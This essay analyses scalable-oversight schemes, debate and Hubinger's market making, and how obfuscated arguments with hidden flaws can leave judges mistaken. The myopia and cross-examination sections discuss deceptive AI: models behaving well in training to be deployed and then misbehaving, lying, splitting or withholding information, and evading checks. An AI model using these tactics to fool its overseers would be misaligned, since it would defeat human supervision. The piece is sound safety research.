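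One model of stalling uses pairs of features, each consisting of an unlikely problem for the true answer and an equally unlikely fix. At first neither affects the judge's belief. The dishonest debater then reveals the problem, the judge abandons the true answer, and the honest debater must use a turn to reveal the fix. In a harsher version, each problem takes several turns to explain away, so the judge can run out of patience before the honest debater has finished.

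Longer debates solve both difficulties. Kovařík and Carey prove that optimal play in a debate of length N leads to the true answer whenever the question depends on at most N features. If it depends on N + 1, the debate can produce the worst possible error. Extra turns are much less useful to a debater who doesn't know where the flaw is, since it can only use them to make more guesses. Kovařík and Carey list debaters with imperfect information as a possible extension, but the debaters they analyse see everything, so obfuscated arguments can't arise in their model.

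They also suggest that designers check whether swapping the speaking order greatly changes the debaters' payoffs. If it does, the debate is probably far from tracking the truth. This check would probably miss an obfuscated argument, because neither debater has a decisive point to save for the last turn.

### Arguing about whether anyone would have found the flaw

A reader of Barnes and Christiano's post proposed that the honest debater start a second debate about whether either side could be expected to find any flaws in the opponent's argument. If the judge decided that neither could, the failure to find a flaw would no longer count in that argument's favour.

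The more likely a search was to find a flaw, the more its failure should reassure the judge. Suppose the judge starts with even odds on whether an argument is sound. If the debaters would find a flaw 95 per cent of the time when there was one, finding none should raise the judge's confidence to about 95 per cent. If they would find it only once in 1,024 attempts, finding none should leave the judge at almost exactly 50 per cent. A second debate that established the probability of finding a flaw would therefore resolve most of the original dispute.

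The honest debater might win such a debate about RSA-2048, where the dishonest argument already looks suspicious. In other subjects, Barnes and Christiano see three ways the proposal could fail. Perhaps the opponent would not have found a flaw in the honest argument. The honest debater may not know whether the opponent would have found one. Or it may know, but be unable to convey its reason to the judge.

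The third possibility is likely to be common among experts, who often rely on experience that the judge lacks. One example, from a reply to the reader, is a physicist who feels that one approach will get messy and another will be cleaner. To justify this feeling step by step, the physicist would have to explain which past problems resemble this one and why, and the opponent could claim that the explanation also contained an error. The dishonest debater could also report the opposite feeling, and a judge without the physicist's experience has little basis for choosing between them.

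Barnes and Christiano think that experts are justified in being 90 per cent confident far more often than they can write, in a reasonable time, an argument that establishes that confidence in steps a layperson can check. An obfuscated argument may look suspicious to the expert, but that makes no difference if the judge can't see why. Kovařík and Carey considered holding a second debate about whether a debater was arguing fairly, but warn that this may sometimes be harder to judge than the original question.

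### Writing the whole argument out

If debaters can't reliably find flaws in arguments too large to write down, the judge can still rely on arguments that the debaters can write down in full. Barnes and Christiano describe this in terms of complexity classes. Debate could settle questions in PSPACE when the debaters had unlimited computation, but they concluded that one can trust only conclusions in MA when debaters are restricted to polynomial time.

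MA stands for Merlin–Arthur. Merlin supplies a complete proof of polynomial length, and Arthur checks it in polynomial time. Arthur may toss coins while checking and may err with some small probability. Without the coins and the chance of error, this is the definition of NP, the class Irving and colleagues used to describe what a judge could already do without debate. By this measure, debate loses almost all of its theoretical advantage.

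The practical loss may be smaller, because the length of the proof is limited by the debaters' computing power rather than the judge's reading speed. A model could write out the million steps of a tree with twenty levels, and other models could check them, although no person would want to read them all. But a tree with sixty levels has about a billion billion steps, too many to write out.

In the comments on Barnes and Christiano's post, another reader suggested that each debater should write a detailed argument at the start and then quote from its opponent's to expose contradictions or unsupported claims. The reply was that this would work for arguments short enough to write down, and that it was close to how debate would probably run in practice. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the burden this approach would place on a model that writes software, which would have to document how and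 why every piece of its code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

Hales did something similar for the Kepler conjecture. He recalls in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (2024) that his proof was not published in full until almost eight years after he submitted it. During the delay, partly to bypass the referees, he started a project to produce a formal version, which spells out every step so that a computer can check it.

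Few decisions outside mathematics have a supporting argument small or robust enough to verify, and Barnes and Christiano believe that many important ones have none. They write that to supervise models that make such decisions, researchers must either identify a restricted class of arguments in which debaters reliably find flaws, or find reasons to trust what a model has learned from data without checking it through debate.

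## What market making pays its adversary to do

In Hubinger's *AI safety via market making*, an adversary, Adv, is rewarded for moving the prediction of a market maker, M, in either direction. Unlike the models in a debate, Adv has no answer to defend.

### The procedure for a yes-or-no question

In the simplest version, M outputs the probability that the judge, H, will answer yes. The procedure starts at step t = 0 with a question Q₀:

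1. M reads Qₜ, which is the question together with everything Adv has said so far, and outputs a probability pₜ.
2. Adv reads Qₜ and writes an argument xₜ. It may put questions to M while doing so.
3. Qₜ and xₜ together form the new text, Qₜ₊₁.
4. The procedure returns to the first step, and continues until M's prediction stops changing or the rounds run out.
5. The judge reads the whole text and states p∗, the judge's own final probability that the answer is yes.

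After training, Hubinger keeps M and discards Adv. A user can then ask M a question and get a prediction immediately, without any arguments. He expects Adv to be of little use by then, because M keeps learning from Adv's arguments and Adv's target keeps changing.

Training adjusts each model to lower its loss, a number that measures how badly it did. The two losses are:

loss of M at step t = −p∗ log(pₜ) − (1 − p∗) log(1 − pₜ)

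loss of Adv at step t = −|pₜ₊₁ − pₜ|

M's loss is lowest when pₜ equals p∗. The formula applies to every prediction M makes, including the first, so M does best by predicting from the start what the judge will think at the end. Adv's loss is the negative of the size of the change in M's prediction, so a bigger change means a lower loss.

Adv's reward therefore measures the change in M's prediction, not the change in the judge's belief. Hubinger's informal description differs slightly, because Adv's goal there is to move the judge's belief as far as possible from M's prediction. The two objectives match once M predicts the judge well. Before that, Adv can also be rewarded for statements that M wrongly predicts will impress the judge. The judge's verdict can enter Adv's reward only at the last step, which has no next prediction. For that step, Hubinger allows designers either to use p∗ instead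 or to run M one more time.

Suppose the question is whether a bridge design is safe, and M starts at 0.60. Adv cites the designer's excellent record, and M moves to 0.85. Adv then points out that the design assumes lorries half as heavy as real ones, and M drops to 0.30. Adv finds nothing else that moves M. The judge reads both arguments and also says 0.30.

| Step | M's prediction | What Adv earns with its next argument | M's loss (natural logarithm) |
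|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.61 |

M's largest loss comes from the prediction it made just after Adv cited the designer's record. Over many such questions, M should learn to change its prediction less when Adv cites a good record, and Adv will then get less reward for citing one. This is how the scheme should discourage misleading arguments. If a later argument would undo an earlier one's effect on the judge, a well-trained M does not change its prediction in response to the earlier one, so Adv gains nothing by making it. This works only if Adv can find the later argument.

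### What a trader would earn

Hubinger got the idea from prediction markets, where a "yes" share pays $1 if some event happens and a "no" share pays $1 if it does not. The price p of a yes share serves as the market's probability for the event, and a no share costs 1 − p. Most traders profit by having better information than the price reflects. Hubinger imagines a trader who can also change the probability of the event, like a gambler who bets on a football match and can bribe the goalkeeper.

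Let the trader have a budget B, too small to shift the price by buying, and let pₐ be the probability of the event after the trader takes some action a. If the action makes the event more likely, the trader first buys B/p yes shares, each worth pₐ on average after the action. If it makes the event less likely, the trader buys B/(1 − p) no shares, each worth 1 − pₐ. Choosing the better of the two gives:

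expected payout = B × max( pₐ/p , (1 − pₐ)/(1 − p) )

At a price of $0.60, $100 buys about 167 yes shares. If the trader raises the probability to 0.90, those shares are worth $150, a return of 50 per cent. The same $100 buys 250 no shares at $0.40 each. If the trader lowers the probability to 0.30, those shares are worth $0.70 each, or $175 in total, a return of 75 per cent.

Both actions move the probability by 0.30, but the downward one earns a higher return because "no" shares were cheaper than "yes" shares. The difference grows as the price approaches 1. At a price of 0.95, pushing the probability up to 1 returns about 5 per cent, while pushing it down by the same amount, to 0.90, returns 100 per cent.

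Adv's loss counts only distance and leaves out this premium for going against the market, so Adv would get 0.30 for either of the two moves from 0.60. Hubinger notes that the trader's payout resembles a plain distance with a different slope on each side of the starting price, which is close enough for most purposes. But the two can rank arguments differently. Starting from 0.60, Adv would get more for moving M to 0.95 than to 0.33, because the first distance is longer. The trader would do better with the move to 0.33, which returns 67.5 per cent, compared with about 58 per cent for the move to 0.95.

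### What a stable price should show

In Hubinger's analogy, the event is the judge's final belief and the trader's actions are arguments. A trader who can influence the event leaves a price alone only when no available action would shift the probability. Hubinger infers that a stable price is approximately the probability the event would have after traders had taken every possible action, even if they have taken none. A stable prediction from M should then be what the judge would believe after hearing every argument on both sides.

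Training runs for a limited number of steps, whereas a market can stay open. Hubinger answers that if each run continues until the price converges, no single further argument should move it much, but a combination of arguments still could. For example, two facts about a bridge may each look harmless but together show that it will fall down. Adv has to fit both into one message, because the first alone may earn no reward.

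For questions with more than two answers, M outputs a probability for every answer the judge might give. M's loss becomes −log of the probability it gave to the judge's actual answer, and Adv's becomes:

loss of Adv at step t = −KL(M(Qₜ₊₁) ‖ M(Qₜ))

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly the old set of probabilities predicts the new one. It is especially large when Adv raises the probability of an answer that M had rated very unlikely. Suppose that, on the holiday question, M gives Alaska 50 per cent, Bali 49 and Hawaii 1. An argument that moves 30 points from Bali to Alaska earns Adv about 0.2, while one that raises Hawaii to 80 and lowers the others to 10 each earns about 3.2.

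Hubinger counts this freedom to raise new answers as an advantage over debate. In a debate about the holiday, the judge hears the best arguments for Alaska and Bali, the answers the two debaters chose. In market making, Adv can also argue for Hawaii, or for any other answer that might persuade the judge. Hubinger concludes that a stable price incorporates every potentially convincing argument and so comes closer to what a person would think on full reflection. He held this view only weakly in the discussion below the proposal, saying that the result is probably better than debate's. The price is also limited to the arguments Adv can produce.

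A price can be stable even when it is wrong. Hubinger accepts that some false arguments may convince the judge more than any true one, even after the judge has heard all the replies. One reader suggested a cruder failure, in which a message persuades the judge to run out of the room and no later argument can move the price because the judge never reads it.

The price might also never settle. Rohin Shah, commenting on *AI safety via market making*, thought it likely that for every answer, including the right one, Adv could say something that would make the judge give a different answer. Suppose the judge wants the sum of 100 numbers, and the true sum is about 1,000. Adv says it picked two at random, got 20 and 30, and so estimates the sum at 2,500, when in fact it picked two of the largest. Hubinger replied that Adv has no lasting reason to try this if some further argument would undo the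 judge's mistake, because M would come to expect the correction. Shah answered that the corrections must all fit into the text the judge reads.

Another reader asked about questions that take far longer to settle than any in training, such as asking an educated person in 1690 whether liberal democracy is a good idea. If every training run stops after a fixed number of rounds, M learns to predict the judge's belief at that point. For the person in 1690, that belief might depend mostly on upbringing and temperament. Hubinger said he would stop at convergence instead, but he could not say what M would do with a question that needed more rounds than any question in training.

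### Why the adversary must be myopic

Hubinger requires both models to be myopic, meaning that each chooses its output only to minimize its loss at that step. The reason comes from an older scheme in Katja Grace's *How to buy a truth from a liar*, which considers a buyer who wants to know whether to follow a plan and can ask only an expert they don't trust. The buyer can verify that each piece of evidence is real but doesn't know what the expert is leaving out. By choosing which evidence to show, the expert can probably make a case for either conclusion.

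Grace's solution is to pay the expert every time the buyer changes their mind within a fixed period. To earn the most, the expert has to leave the buyer with the correct conclusion, because if the buyer were still wrong, the expert could reveal the remaining evidence and be paid for one more change of mind. The buyer might cheat by never admitting to a change, so Grace suggests tying the stated belief to a bet or a course of action. Market making doesn't have this problem, because Adv's reward depends on M's recorded predictions.

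Paul Christiano examined Grace's scheme and, according to Hubinger, decided it was untenable. A liar who plans ahead makes the most money by splitting the information into arbitrarily small pieces.

Adv's reward creates the same temptation. Suppose Adv knows ten facts in favour of a claim and ten against it. M starts at 0.50, and each fact is just strong enough to move M from 0.50 to 0.70, or back again if it points the other way. A myopic Adv states all ten favourable facts at once, which takes M almost to 1, and then all ten unfavourable ones, which bring M back to 0.50. It earns about 1 in total. An Adv that plans ahead alternates single facts, moves M by 0.20 twenty times and earns 4. The judge ends up with the same information either way, but the second method takes twenty rounds instead of two, and if the run stopped after nine it would leave M at 0.70. (These figures assume that M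 takes each fact at face value. An M that expected the pattern would stop moving.)

Real markets have a similar weakness. Chen, Reeves and colleagues studied market scoring rules, which reward a trader for improving the market's forecast of an event. A trader who thinks only about the current trade does best by revealing what they know. One who expects to trade again can sometimes gain by hiding information or by bluffing (trading as if they had different information). This supports Hubinger's demand for myopia, but it does not show that a myopic Adv would be truthful, because the traders' rewards depend on what eventually happens, whereas Adv's depends only on how far M moves.

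Hubinger considers the need for myopia an advantage because he thinks almost any training method will require some form of it. In the discussion, he said that for him the main point of market making is to get a result similar to debate's through a mechanism more compatible with myopia. A debater must care only about the current debate. If it cared about its results across many debates, it might behave well during training so that people would deploy it, and misbehave afterwards. Debaters do plan within a debate, however, so designers would have to determine whether the planning stops where the debate ends. In market making, neither model should plan across steps at all, and Hubinger expects it to be easier to detect whether such planning exists than to measure how far it reaches. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025), which adapts market making to groups of language models that trade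 with one another, also presents step-by-step optimisation as an intended advantage.

Hubinger would enforce the condition by having the judge, with M's help, estimate the probability that each model is not myopic, and adding that estimate to the model's loss. M would need training on many questions about oversight before it could help much.

### Shah's coins

Shah doubted that training would lead to the truth even with a myopic Adv. In his example, someone has flipped N coins and the judge wants to know how many came up heads. M and Adv can see all the coins, but the judge sees only those Adv reveals, one at a time. The judge's estimate is the number of heads revealed so far plus half the number of coins still hidden, which is sensible if Adv picks the coins at random.

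If 600 of 1,000 coins are heads and Adv reveals ten, six of the ten are heads on average, so the judge's final estimate is about 6 + 495 = 501. M has the true count of 600, but its loss depends on the judge's final answer, so it predicts 501. Each time Adv reveals a coin, the judge's estimate changes by half a coin, up for heads and down for tails. M can't predict which coin will come next, so its prediction shifts too, by about 0.48 on average for the first reveal. Over ten reveals, Adv collects nearly 5 points, and M's prediction never gets near 600.

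The shortage of rounds explains part of this failure, since the judge learns very little from ten coins out of 1,000. If Adv had enough rounds to reveal every coin, M could predict 600 from the start and the judge would eventually agree. But then M's prediction would never move and Adv would get no reward. Shah pointed out that Adv could do better by sometimes revealing a random coin and sometimes revealing nothing. M could not predict which coins the judge would see, so its prediction would have to shift as they appeared, and Adv would have a positive expected reward at every step. Shah argued that even a myopic Adv would therefore have an incentive to be unpredictable.

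Hubinger replied that such an Adv is not myopic in the sense he means. His Adv treats M as given and chooses the argument that will move M the most, while Shah's also considers how its own habits shaped M during earlier training. Hubinger compared this to the difference between causal decision theory, in which an agent weighs only what its action causes, and other theories, such as evidential decision theory, in which it also weighs what its choice indicates about things it can't affect. He wants a myopic agent that follows causal decision theory because he believes the other kind could still be deceptive.

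This answers Shah's point about Adv's motives, but it leaves the truthful outcome fragile. If M always predicts 600 and nothing changes its prediction, a causal, myopic Adv gets zero reward whatever it does, so it has no incentive to create confusion or to keep revealing coins. If it reveals nothing, the judge has no evidence and answers 500, and training then moves M's prediction away from the truth.

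Shah had a related mathematical objection. Debate is a zero-sum game, and he thought one could prove that a model trained against itself settles into the game's equilibrium. Market making isn't a game in the usual sense, because Adv is trained to ignore the future even though its arguments determine what it will face at the next step. He guessed that M would not end up reporting the number of heads, even with unlimited data and model capacity. Hubinger conceded that a myopic training method only avoids rewarding the wrong kind of planning and doesn't guarantee the right kind of myopia. He would add checks on the models' internal workings, but he said it was still fairly unknown whether they would succeed.

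### One adversary and no defender

Adv can argue in either direction, so it sometimes has a reason to refute itself. Suppose it tells a lie that moves M from 0.60 to 0.90. At the next step, it can gain another 0.30 by exposing the lie and bringing M back to 0.60. A myopic Adv has no incentive to protect its earlier statements. Hubinger adds cross-examination, which lets the later Adv question a saved copy of its earlier self or inspect that copy's internal workings for signs that it knew the statement was false. As M learns that lies get exposed, it stops moving in response to them, and Adv no longer gains by lying.

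Adv has much less reason to defend a true claim when M already assigns it a high probability. If that probability is 0.95, further evidence for the claim can increase Adv's reward by at most 0.05, while a misleading argument that lowers it to 0.50 gives Adv a reward of 0.45. Adv can then get more reward by moving M back toward the truth, but only after the misleading argument has worked. In a debate about the same claim, the honest debater would have a reward at stake from the start.

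In *Of arguments and wagers* (2014), Christiano described a scheme in which the judge does depend on a defender. Two experts, Alice and Bob, disagree and bet on what the judge, Judy, will believe after hearing their arguments. If each offers to risk $200 to win $100, Judy can accept both bets and make a sure profit of $100, which pays for the time she spends listening. If they will bet only at nearly the same odds, she adopts those odds and skips the argument. As in market making, the payoffs depend on Judy's belief, not on the facts. Christiano later commented that the scheme works if one of the experts argues for the truth, and fails if both want to convince Judy of the same falsehood. Hubinger's scheme doesn't rely on finding such an expert, because Adv will argue for the truth whenever doing so moves M's prediction the furthest.

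The judge also has a harder task in market making than in debate. Shah observed that a debate judge only has to recognise the better of two arguments, whereas a market-making judge has to reach the right conclusion from whatever Adv has said.

Neither scheme directly rewards correctness. Debate rewards winning the judge's verdict, and market making rewards Adv for moving M's prediction of that verdict. But when a debate judge chooses a false answer over a true one, the honest debater loses, so it has a reason to prevent the mistake. In market making, M's loss is just as low for predicting a mistaken verdict as for predicting a correct one, and Adv is not penalized if the judge ends up wrong.

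Adv has a reason to correct the judge only if it could earn more reward by doing so. If M's prediction for a false claim is 0.95, Adv could earn up to 0.95 by refuting it, far more than it could earn by supporting a true claim with the same prediction. But if the false claim rests on an obfuscated argument and Adv can't find the flaw, M's prediction may stay at 0.95 and look as stable as it would for a true claim.

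## How a hidden flaw survives in market making

Suppose the question is again whether a bridge design is safe. It isn't, and both M and Adv are confident of that because the design resembles several that failed. Neither can explain the resemblance in steps that the judge could check. Adv writes an obfuscated argument that the bridge is safe. The argument has 1,024 steps, one of them is false, and neither model knows which. (The numbers here are illustrations. A real Adv could check 1,024 steps one by one, so the figure stands for any number of steps too large for Adv to check.)

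M's prediction starts at 0.50. The argument would convince the judge, so the prediction moves to 0.90 and Adv earns 0.40. Adv can now gain most by lowering that prediction. If it named the false step, the judge would check that step and might drop to 0.10, which would earn Adv 0.80. A blind guess has one chance in 1,024 of being right, so it earns less than 0.001 on average. If Adv can check 100 steps before responding, it earns about 0.08 on average, but the search fails nine times in ten. When the search fails, Adv can only report that one of the 1,024 steps must be wrong.

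How far the price falls depends on how the judge treats this complaint. The table gives the final prices for two kinds of judge, including those for a safe bridge whose 1,024-step argument is entirely sound.

| Bridge | Judge who gives the complaint little weight | Judge who takes it seriously |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe, one false step | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| Safe, no false step | 0.89 | 0.50 |

A judge who gives the complaint little weight leaves the price of a false claim at 0.89. A judge who takes it seriously stops believing that the unsafe bridge is safe, but also stops believing that the safe one is, because Adv earns 0.40 by raising the same doubt about a sound argument. As in debate, an objection that names no flaw applies equally well to both arguments, so a judge who gives it moderate weight would also give both bridges the same price.

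Hubinger infers from a stable price that no argument would change the judge's mind. But such an argument exists for the unsafe bridge, and it can be as short as "Step 417 is false", if 417 is the flawed step. The stable price shows only that Adv did not find it. M then learns to predict 0.89 from the start, and a user who later asks about the bridge sees only that number. Hubinger acknowledges in *AI safety via market making* that yes-or-no answers might not be very useful without an explanation, since M will certainly get some of them wrong.

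### What the rewards leave out

M's loss depends only on how well it predicts the judge, not on whether the bridge is safe. Suppose M estimates a 0.05 chance that the bridge is safe but predicts that the judge will finish at 0.89. Its loss is about 0.35 if it reports 0.89 and about 2.67 if it reports 0.05. Training therefore pushes M to report the judge's mistaken estimate instead of its own.

An honest debater wins a debate by exposing a flaw, whether or not anyone expected it, but in market making Adv earns nothing by exposing a flaw that M's prediction already reflects. Adv then has no reason to show the judge evidence, as in Shah's coin example, and M's prediction moves away from the truth. One reader of the proposal suspected that the only stable outcome for M and Adv might be a random mixture of behaviours that gives the true answer some of the time.

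A falsehood that persuades the judge earns Adv a reward until M learns what usually follows it. After that, M's prediction stops moving when M sees the falsehood. This happens if a correction usually follows, as Hubinger hopes, but also if none does, because the prediction then already starts at 0.90. Adv's reward for the falsehood falls to zero either way, so someone watching only the rewards could not tell whether M had learned to discount the lie or to predict that the judge would believe it. *From Competition to Coordination* lists defending the market maker against false claims among the remaining practical challenges.

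### Cross-examining an Adv that has not lied

Hubinger expects that questioning and inspecting a saved copy of the earlier Adv will deter any lie the later Adv would catch. He writes that this "hopefully should be all ways of lying".

An obfuscated argument need not contain a lie in this sense, because Adv doesn't know which step is false. If the later Adv asks the copy about any one step, the copy can truthfully answer that the step is about 99.9 per cent likely to be true. It can give the same answer for all 1,024 steps without contradicting itself. An inspection therefore finds no step that the copy knew to be false.

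Asking the copy whether it believed the conclusion would help only if designers could trust it to answer truthfully. If they could, they would not need market making, just as they would not need debate. An Adv that searches only for text that changes M's prediction may also have no opinion about the bridge.

Cross-examination might do more for the safe bridge. If Adv says a step is wrong but believes every step is right, it is lying, and a later Adv might expose the lie. Adv can avoid this risk by saying that it has not checked every step and that one of them may be wrong, which is true of both bridges.

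Hubinger's checks on M test for deception and for planning across steps. An M that predicts 0.89 for the unsafe bridge is accurately predicting what a mistaken judge will believe, which involves neither deception nor planning across steps.

### Adding up a long list

Shah also doubted that market making could handle arguments too long for the judge to read, even without a hidden flaw. He hoped that a debate transcript of t statements could settle a question whose full argument tree grows exponentially with t. In market making, M can at best predict what the judge would think after reading the t most relevant arguments without trusting their source. Shah expected the actual result to be somewhat worse, since Adv looks for the most persuasive arguments, not the most relevant ones. He compared debate to PSPACE and market making to NP, where the judge must be given complete evidence that is short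 enough to verify.

Shah's example was the sum of N numbers, where each argument may mention only two numbers and state their sum. In debate, the transcript's length grows with log N, because the debaters can halve the list repeatedly, as in the prime-counting game, until one addition remains. For 1,024 numbers this takes about ten rounds. In market making, the judge has no reason to trust Adv's total for half the list, so Adv has to show all 1,023 additions. Shah concluded that market making would either perform worse than debate with transcripts of the same length or take more compute to train with longer ones.

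Hubinger replied that Adv could cite M's own predictions as evidence. His judge listens to only two kinds of argument:

- The sum of a list containing one number is that number.
- The sum of a longer list is z, because M's most likely answer for the first half is x, its most likely answer for the second half is y, and x + y = z.

Suppose M predicts a total of 20 for the list 3, 5, 2, 7, but predicts 8 for the first half and 9 for the second. Adv cites the predictions for the two halves, the judge adds them to get 17, and M has to change its prediction. If M had been wrong about the first half, Adv could have corrected it by citing 3 and 5 when that half was the question. A market is unexploitable if no permitted argument would move M. Starting from lists of one number and working upwards, Hubinger proves that such a market gives the right sum for a list of any length before Adv has said anything.

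Hubinger then extended the method from sums to other computations. His updated list of results, in *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, places debate at PSPACE and market making at EXP, the class of problems that a computer can solve in exponential time. EXP contains PSPACE, so this reverses Shah's ranking, although debate with cross-examination ranks higher still, at NEXP. He also argued that market making would reach every problem an algorithm can decide if texts could include pointers to other texts too long for the judge to read in full.

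These results describe an M with the lowest possible loss. One reader objected that no physical machine can solve problems this hard, so an argument that the optimum is safe does not show that any model people could build is safe. Hubinger agreed with the gist and said that researchers need guarantees that hold away from the optimum. Another commenter pointed out that M is more likely to have made a mistake somewhere in a longer chain of cited answers, and a correct final answer then no longer reliably lowers M's loss. If each of the 1,023 additions has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, all are right only about 36 per cent of the time.

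The proof also doesn't require the search that Adv fails at in the bridge example. Adv can correct a sum by getting two answers from M and adding them, but to correct the bridge argument it has to find one flawed step among more steps than it can check. Querying M about larger parts of the argument may not narrow the search, because M predicts what the judge would believe about each part, and the judge may find the parts as convincing as the whole.

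### Circular support

Shah objected that Hubinger's judge has to trust M on questions the judge can't check. If M gives a nonsensical answer to one of these, Adv can cite it, and training will treat the judge's resulting belief as the right prediction.

The sums avoid this because every claim rests on claims about shorter lists, until the support reaches single numbers. Nothing guarantees that other arguments will lead to simpler questions. Suppose M believes that 8 − 5 = 2 and that 2 + 5 = 8. Adv can support the subtraction by citing M's answer to the addition, and the addition by citing M's answer to the subtraction. The judge checks the algebra, finds that each equation follows from the other, and accepts both. (Shah asked readers to imagine equations so long that the judge could check the algebra but not the totals.)

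M's loss does not push M out of the circle, because M predicts the judge correctly both times. Hubinger notes in his proposal that M's own output can affect whether its predictions are true. This happens routinely when Adv quotes M to the judge.

Shah allowed that the problem might be unimportant, since a claim usually has a huge number of possible supports and they are very unlikely to all fail in the same way. Another reader described how correct answers might spread through training. If M has the wrong total for a list, Adv can point out that the last number is 12, that M puts the sum of the others at 143, and that the total must therefore be 155. A judge who knows that a half-trained M is more reliable on simpler questions should find this more convincing than a roundabout subtraction.

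The same reader thought the idea much less natural outside computation, where there may be no obvious simpler case. For example, it is unclear whether the safety of a bridge's foundations is a simpler question than the safety of the bridge. Hubinger believed a judge could in theory insist on ever simpler questions for any computable claim, but Shah answered that no judge would manage this in practice.

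Shah tentatively thought debate was less vulnerable to the problem. A debate follows a path down the argument, so the opponent can point out when the path returns to where it started. If the circle is too long to fit in the transcript, the opponent can't show it, and Shah hoped the debate would then end in a stalemate.

### Questions the model cannot answer

A judge who relies on M's answers to smaller questions is doing something close to iterated amplification, a training scheme that Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei introduced in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018). A person breaks a hard question into subquestions, a model answers them, and the person combines the answers. The model then learns to give the combined answer directly, which prepares it to help with harder questions. To save the person's time, a second model learns to imitate how the person chooses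 subquestions and combines the answers. The scheme assumes that people can break down complex tasks this way, which its inventors argue is realistic.

Amplification has no adversary, but it has its own version of the obfuscated argument. A reply to Barnes and Christiano's post describes this as breaking a question into subquestions that include some the model can't answer. Such a breakdown can lead to a wrong answer and still look the same as a good breakdown unless somebody unpacks the entire tree. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard the vulnerability as common to many recursive approaches.

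The factoring argument from debate shows how the same problem could enter market making. Suppose Adv claims that RSA-2048 is prime. It divides the possible factors into 1,000 ranges that are equally likely to contain one. The number has two prime factors, so the best M can do is give each range about a 99.8 per cent chance of being empty. M's most likely answer for every range is therefore "no factor here". Adv cites all 1,000 answers, which together imply the false conclusion that RSA-2048 is prime.

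A judge who looked at M's probabilities would notice that 1,000 doubts of 0.2 per cent each add up to a large chance that a factor exists, but M may have equally small doubts about the steps of a sound argument. In amplification, a sensible person might use a primality test instead of this breakdown. In market making, Adv chooses the breakdown and is rewarded most for the one that moves M's prediction furthest.

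Amplification can also be circular. In an example from the same discussion as Shah's equations, someone who wants to know 100 + 100 asks an assistant for 2 × 100. That assistant asks a second one for 100 + 100, and the second answers 150. Adding more assistants doesn't help if they keep breaking up the question in the same way. Hubinger agreed that unless each subquestion is smaller than the one before, the scheme may have several stable answers, and whatever selects among them could strongly influence the result.

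### Booby-trapped securities

Buyers in financial markets also have every reason to look for flaws. *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (Arora, Barak and colleagues, 2012) analysed collateralised debt obligations, securities whose payments depend on a pool of loans or other assets.

In the simplest model, a seller owns many classes of assets. Some classes are lemons, whose assets always default, and every other asset has an even chance of defaulting. The seller knows which classes are lemons, while buyers know only roughly how many to expect. The seller divides the assets among many pools and, for each pool, sells a product that pays a fixed sum unless too many of the pool's assets default. If the seller fills the pools at random, the lemons spread out and do little damage, but a dishonest seller concentrates them in a few pools.

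A small share of lemons is enough to ruin a pool. In a pool of 10,000 ordinary assets, for example, about 5,000 will default, with a standard deviation of 50. A product that pays unless more than 5,150 assets default will fail to pay about 0.1 per cent of the time. If 600 of the assets are replaced with lemons, the expected number of defaults rises to 5,300, and the product almost never pays.

All transactions in the model are public, so buyers can see which assets are in which pool. A buyer with unlimited computing power could check every possible set of lemon classes to see whether any appears too often in some group of pools. This amounts to finding an unusually dense cluster of connections hidden in a large random network, which computer scientists believe no feasible algorithm can do for suitable sizes. If they are right, real buyers can't distinguish a booby-trapped portfolio from an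 honest one, and in this model lemons cost them more than if the seller had sold the assets directly. An honest seller also seems to have no direct way to prove that a portfolio contains no trap, although Arora and colleagues offer tamper-proof designs for their simple setting.

The buyers already stand to lose money, so a larger incentive to find the trap would add little. Their difficulty, like Adv's, is the amount of computation the search takes. The result depends on an unproven assumption about the network problem, and it does not show that any bank built such a trap. The seller knows where the lemons are, so an investigator who could read the seller's records would find them, whereas the writer of an obfuscated argument may not know where its flaw is.

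### Paying for evidence and for corrections

*Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) proposes a market that accepts evidence alongside bets and can use that evidence to settle questions that no future event will decide. For example, traders betting on which of two language models is better at a task could submit test questions, and the models' results would set each model's chance of being picked as the winner. The paper proves that a trader can gain only a very small amount by withholding evidence. However, it assumes that traders already have their evidence, and it explicitly leaves the cost of acquiring it out of the model. Such a market would therefore give a trader who knows the false step a reason to report it, but the theorem doesn't address whether anyone would or could search for it.

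Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026), in *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*, study a problem closer to Hubinger's. Buyers can't tell what information is worth until they see it. An earlier design let a language model inspect the information and decide whether to buy, but a seller can still mislead the model by leaving something out. In one example, a buyer gives an event a 10 per cent chance. A striking claim raises this to 40 per cent, and the context for the claim lowers it to 20 per cent. A seller who knows both does better to offer only the claim, because the buyer values it more without the context.

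Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh's recursive inspection protocol lets the buyer's model buy information about the information on offer, then information about that, down to a fixed depth. The model keeps everything it buys until the final decision. Suppose the buyer is choosing between rice and legumes. One seller offers a warning that legumes are toxic, and another offers the fact that boiling removes the toxins. A model that used the fact about boiling only to assess the warning, and then forgot it, would choose rice even when boiled legumes were better. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that a buyer who doesn't yet know what sellers will offer should expect to do at least as well with their protocol as with any other that relies only on purchased information.

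The protocol suits sellers who can easily look up what they know. For training AI models, which need effort to generate information, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh offer a related scheme called the marginal value mechanism, which generalises market making beyond forecasting. Copies of one model take turns adding information until no copy expects to gain by adding more. Once the evaluator has all the information, it rewards each copy according to how much its contribution improved the evaluator's decision.

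Rewarding copies with hindsight removes one fault of Adv's reward. Suppose the evaluator forecasts whether the bridge is safe and scores forecasts with a logarithmic rule. A copy that moves the forecast from 0.50 to 0.90 loses about 0.51 if a later copy brings it back to 0.50 for good, whereas Adv would keep its reward of 0.40. But if nobody finds the false step and the forecast stays at 0.90, the copy that wrote the obfuscated argument gets a reward of about 0.37.

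Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh expect later copies to prevent this. They reason that if a contribution looks good by itself but bad given everything the models know, the next copy can "easily generate" a correction from that shared knowledge. This assumes the correction is easy to find, but in an obfuscated argument, the location of the false step may follow logically from what every copy knows and still take more computation to work out than any copy can perform.

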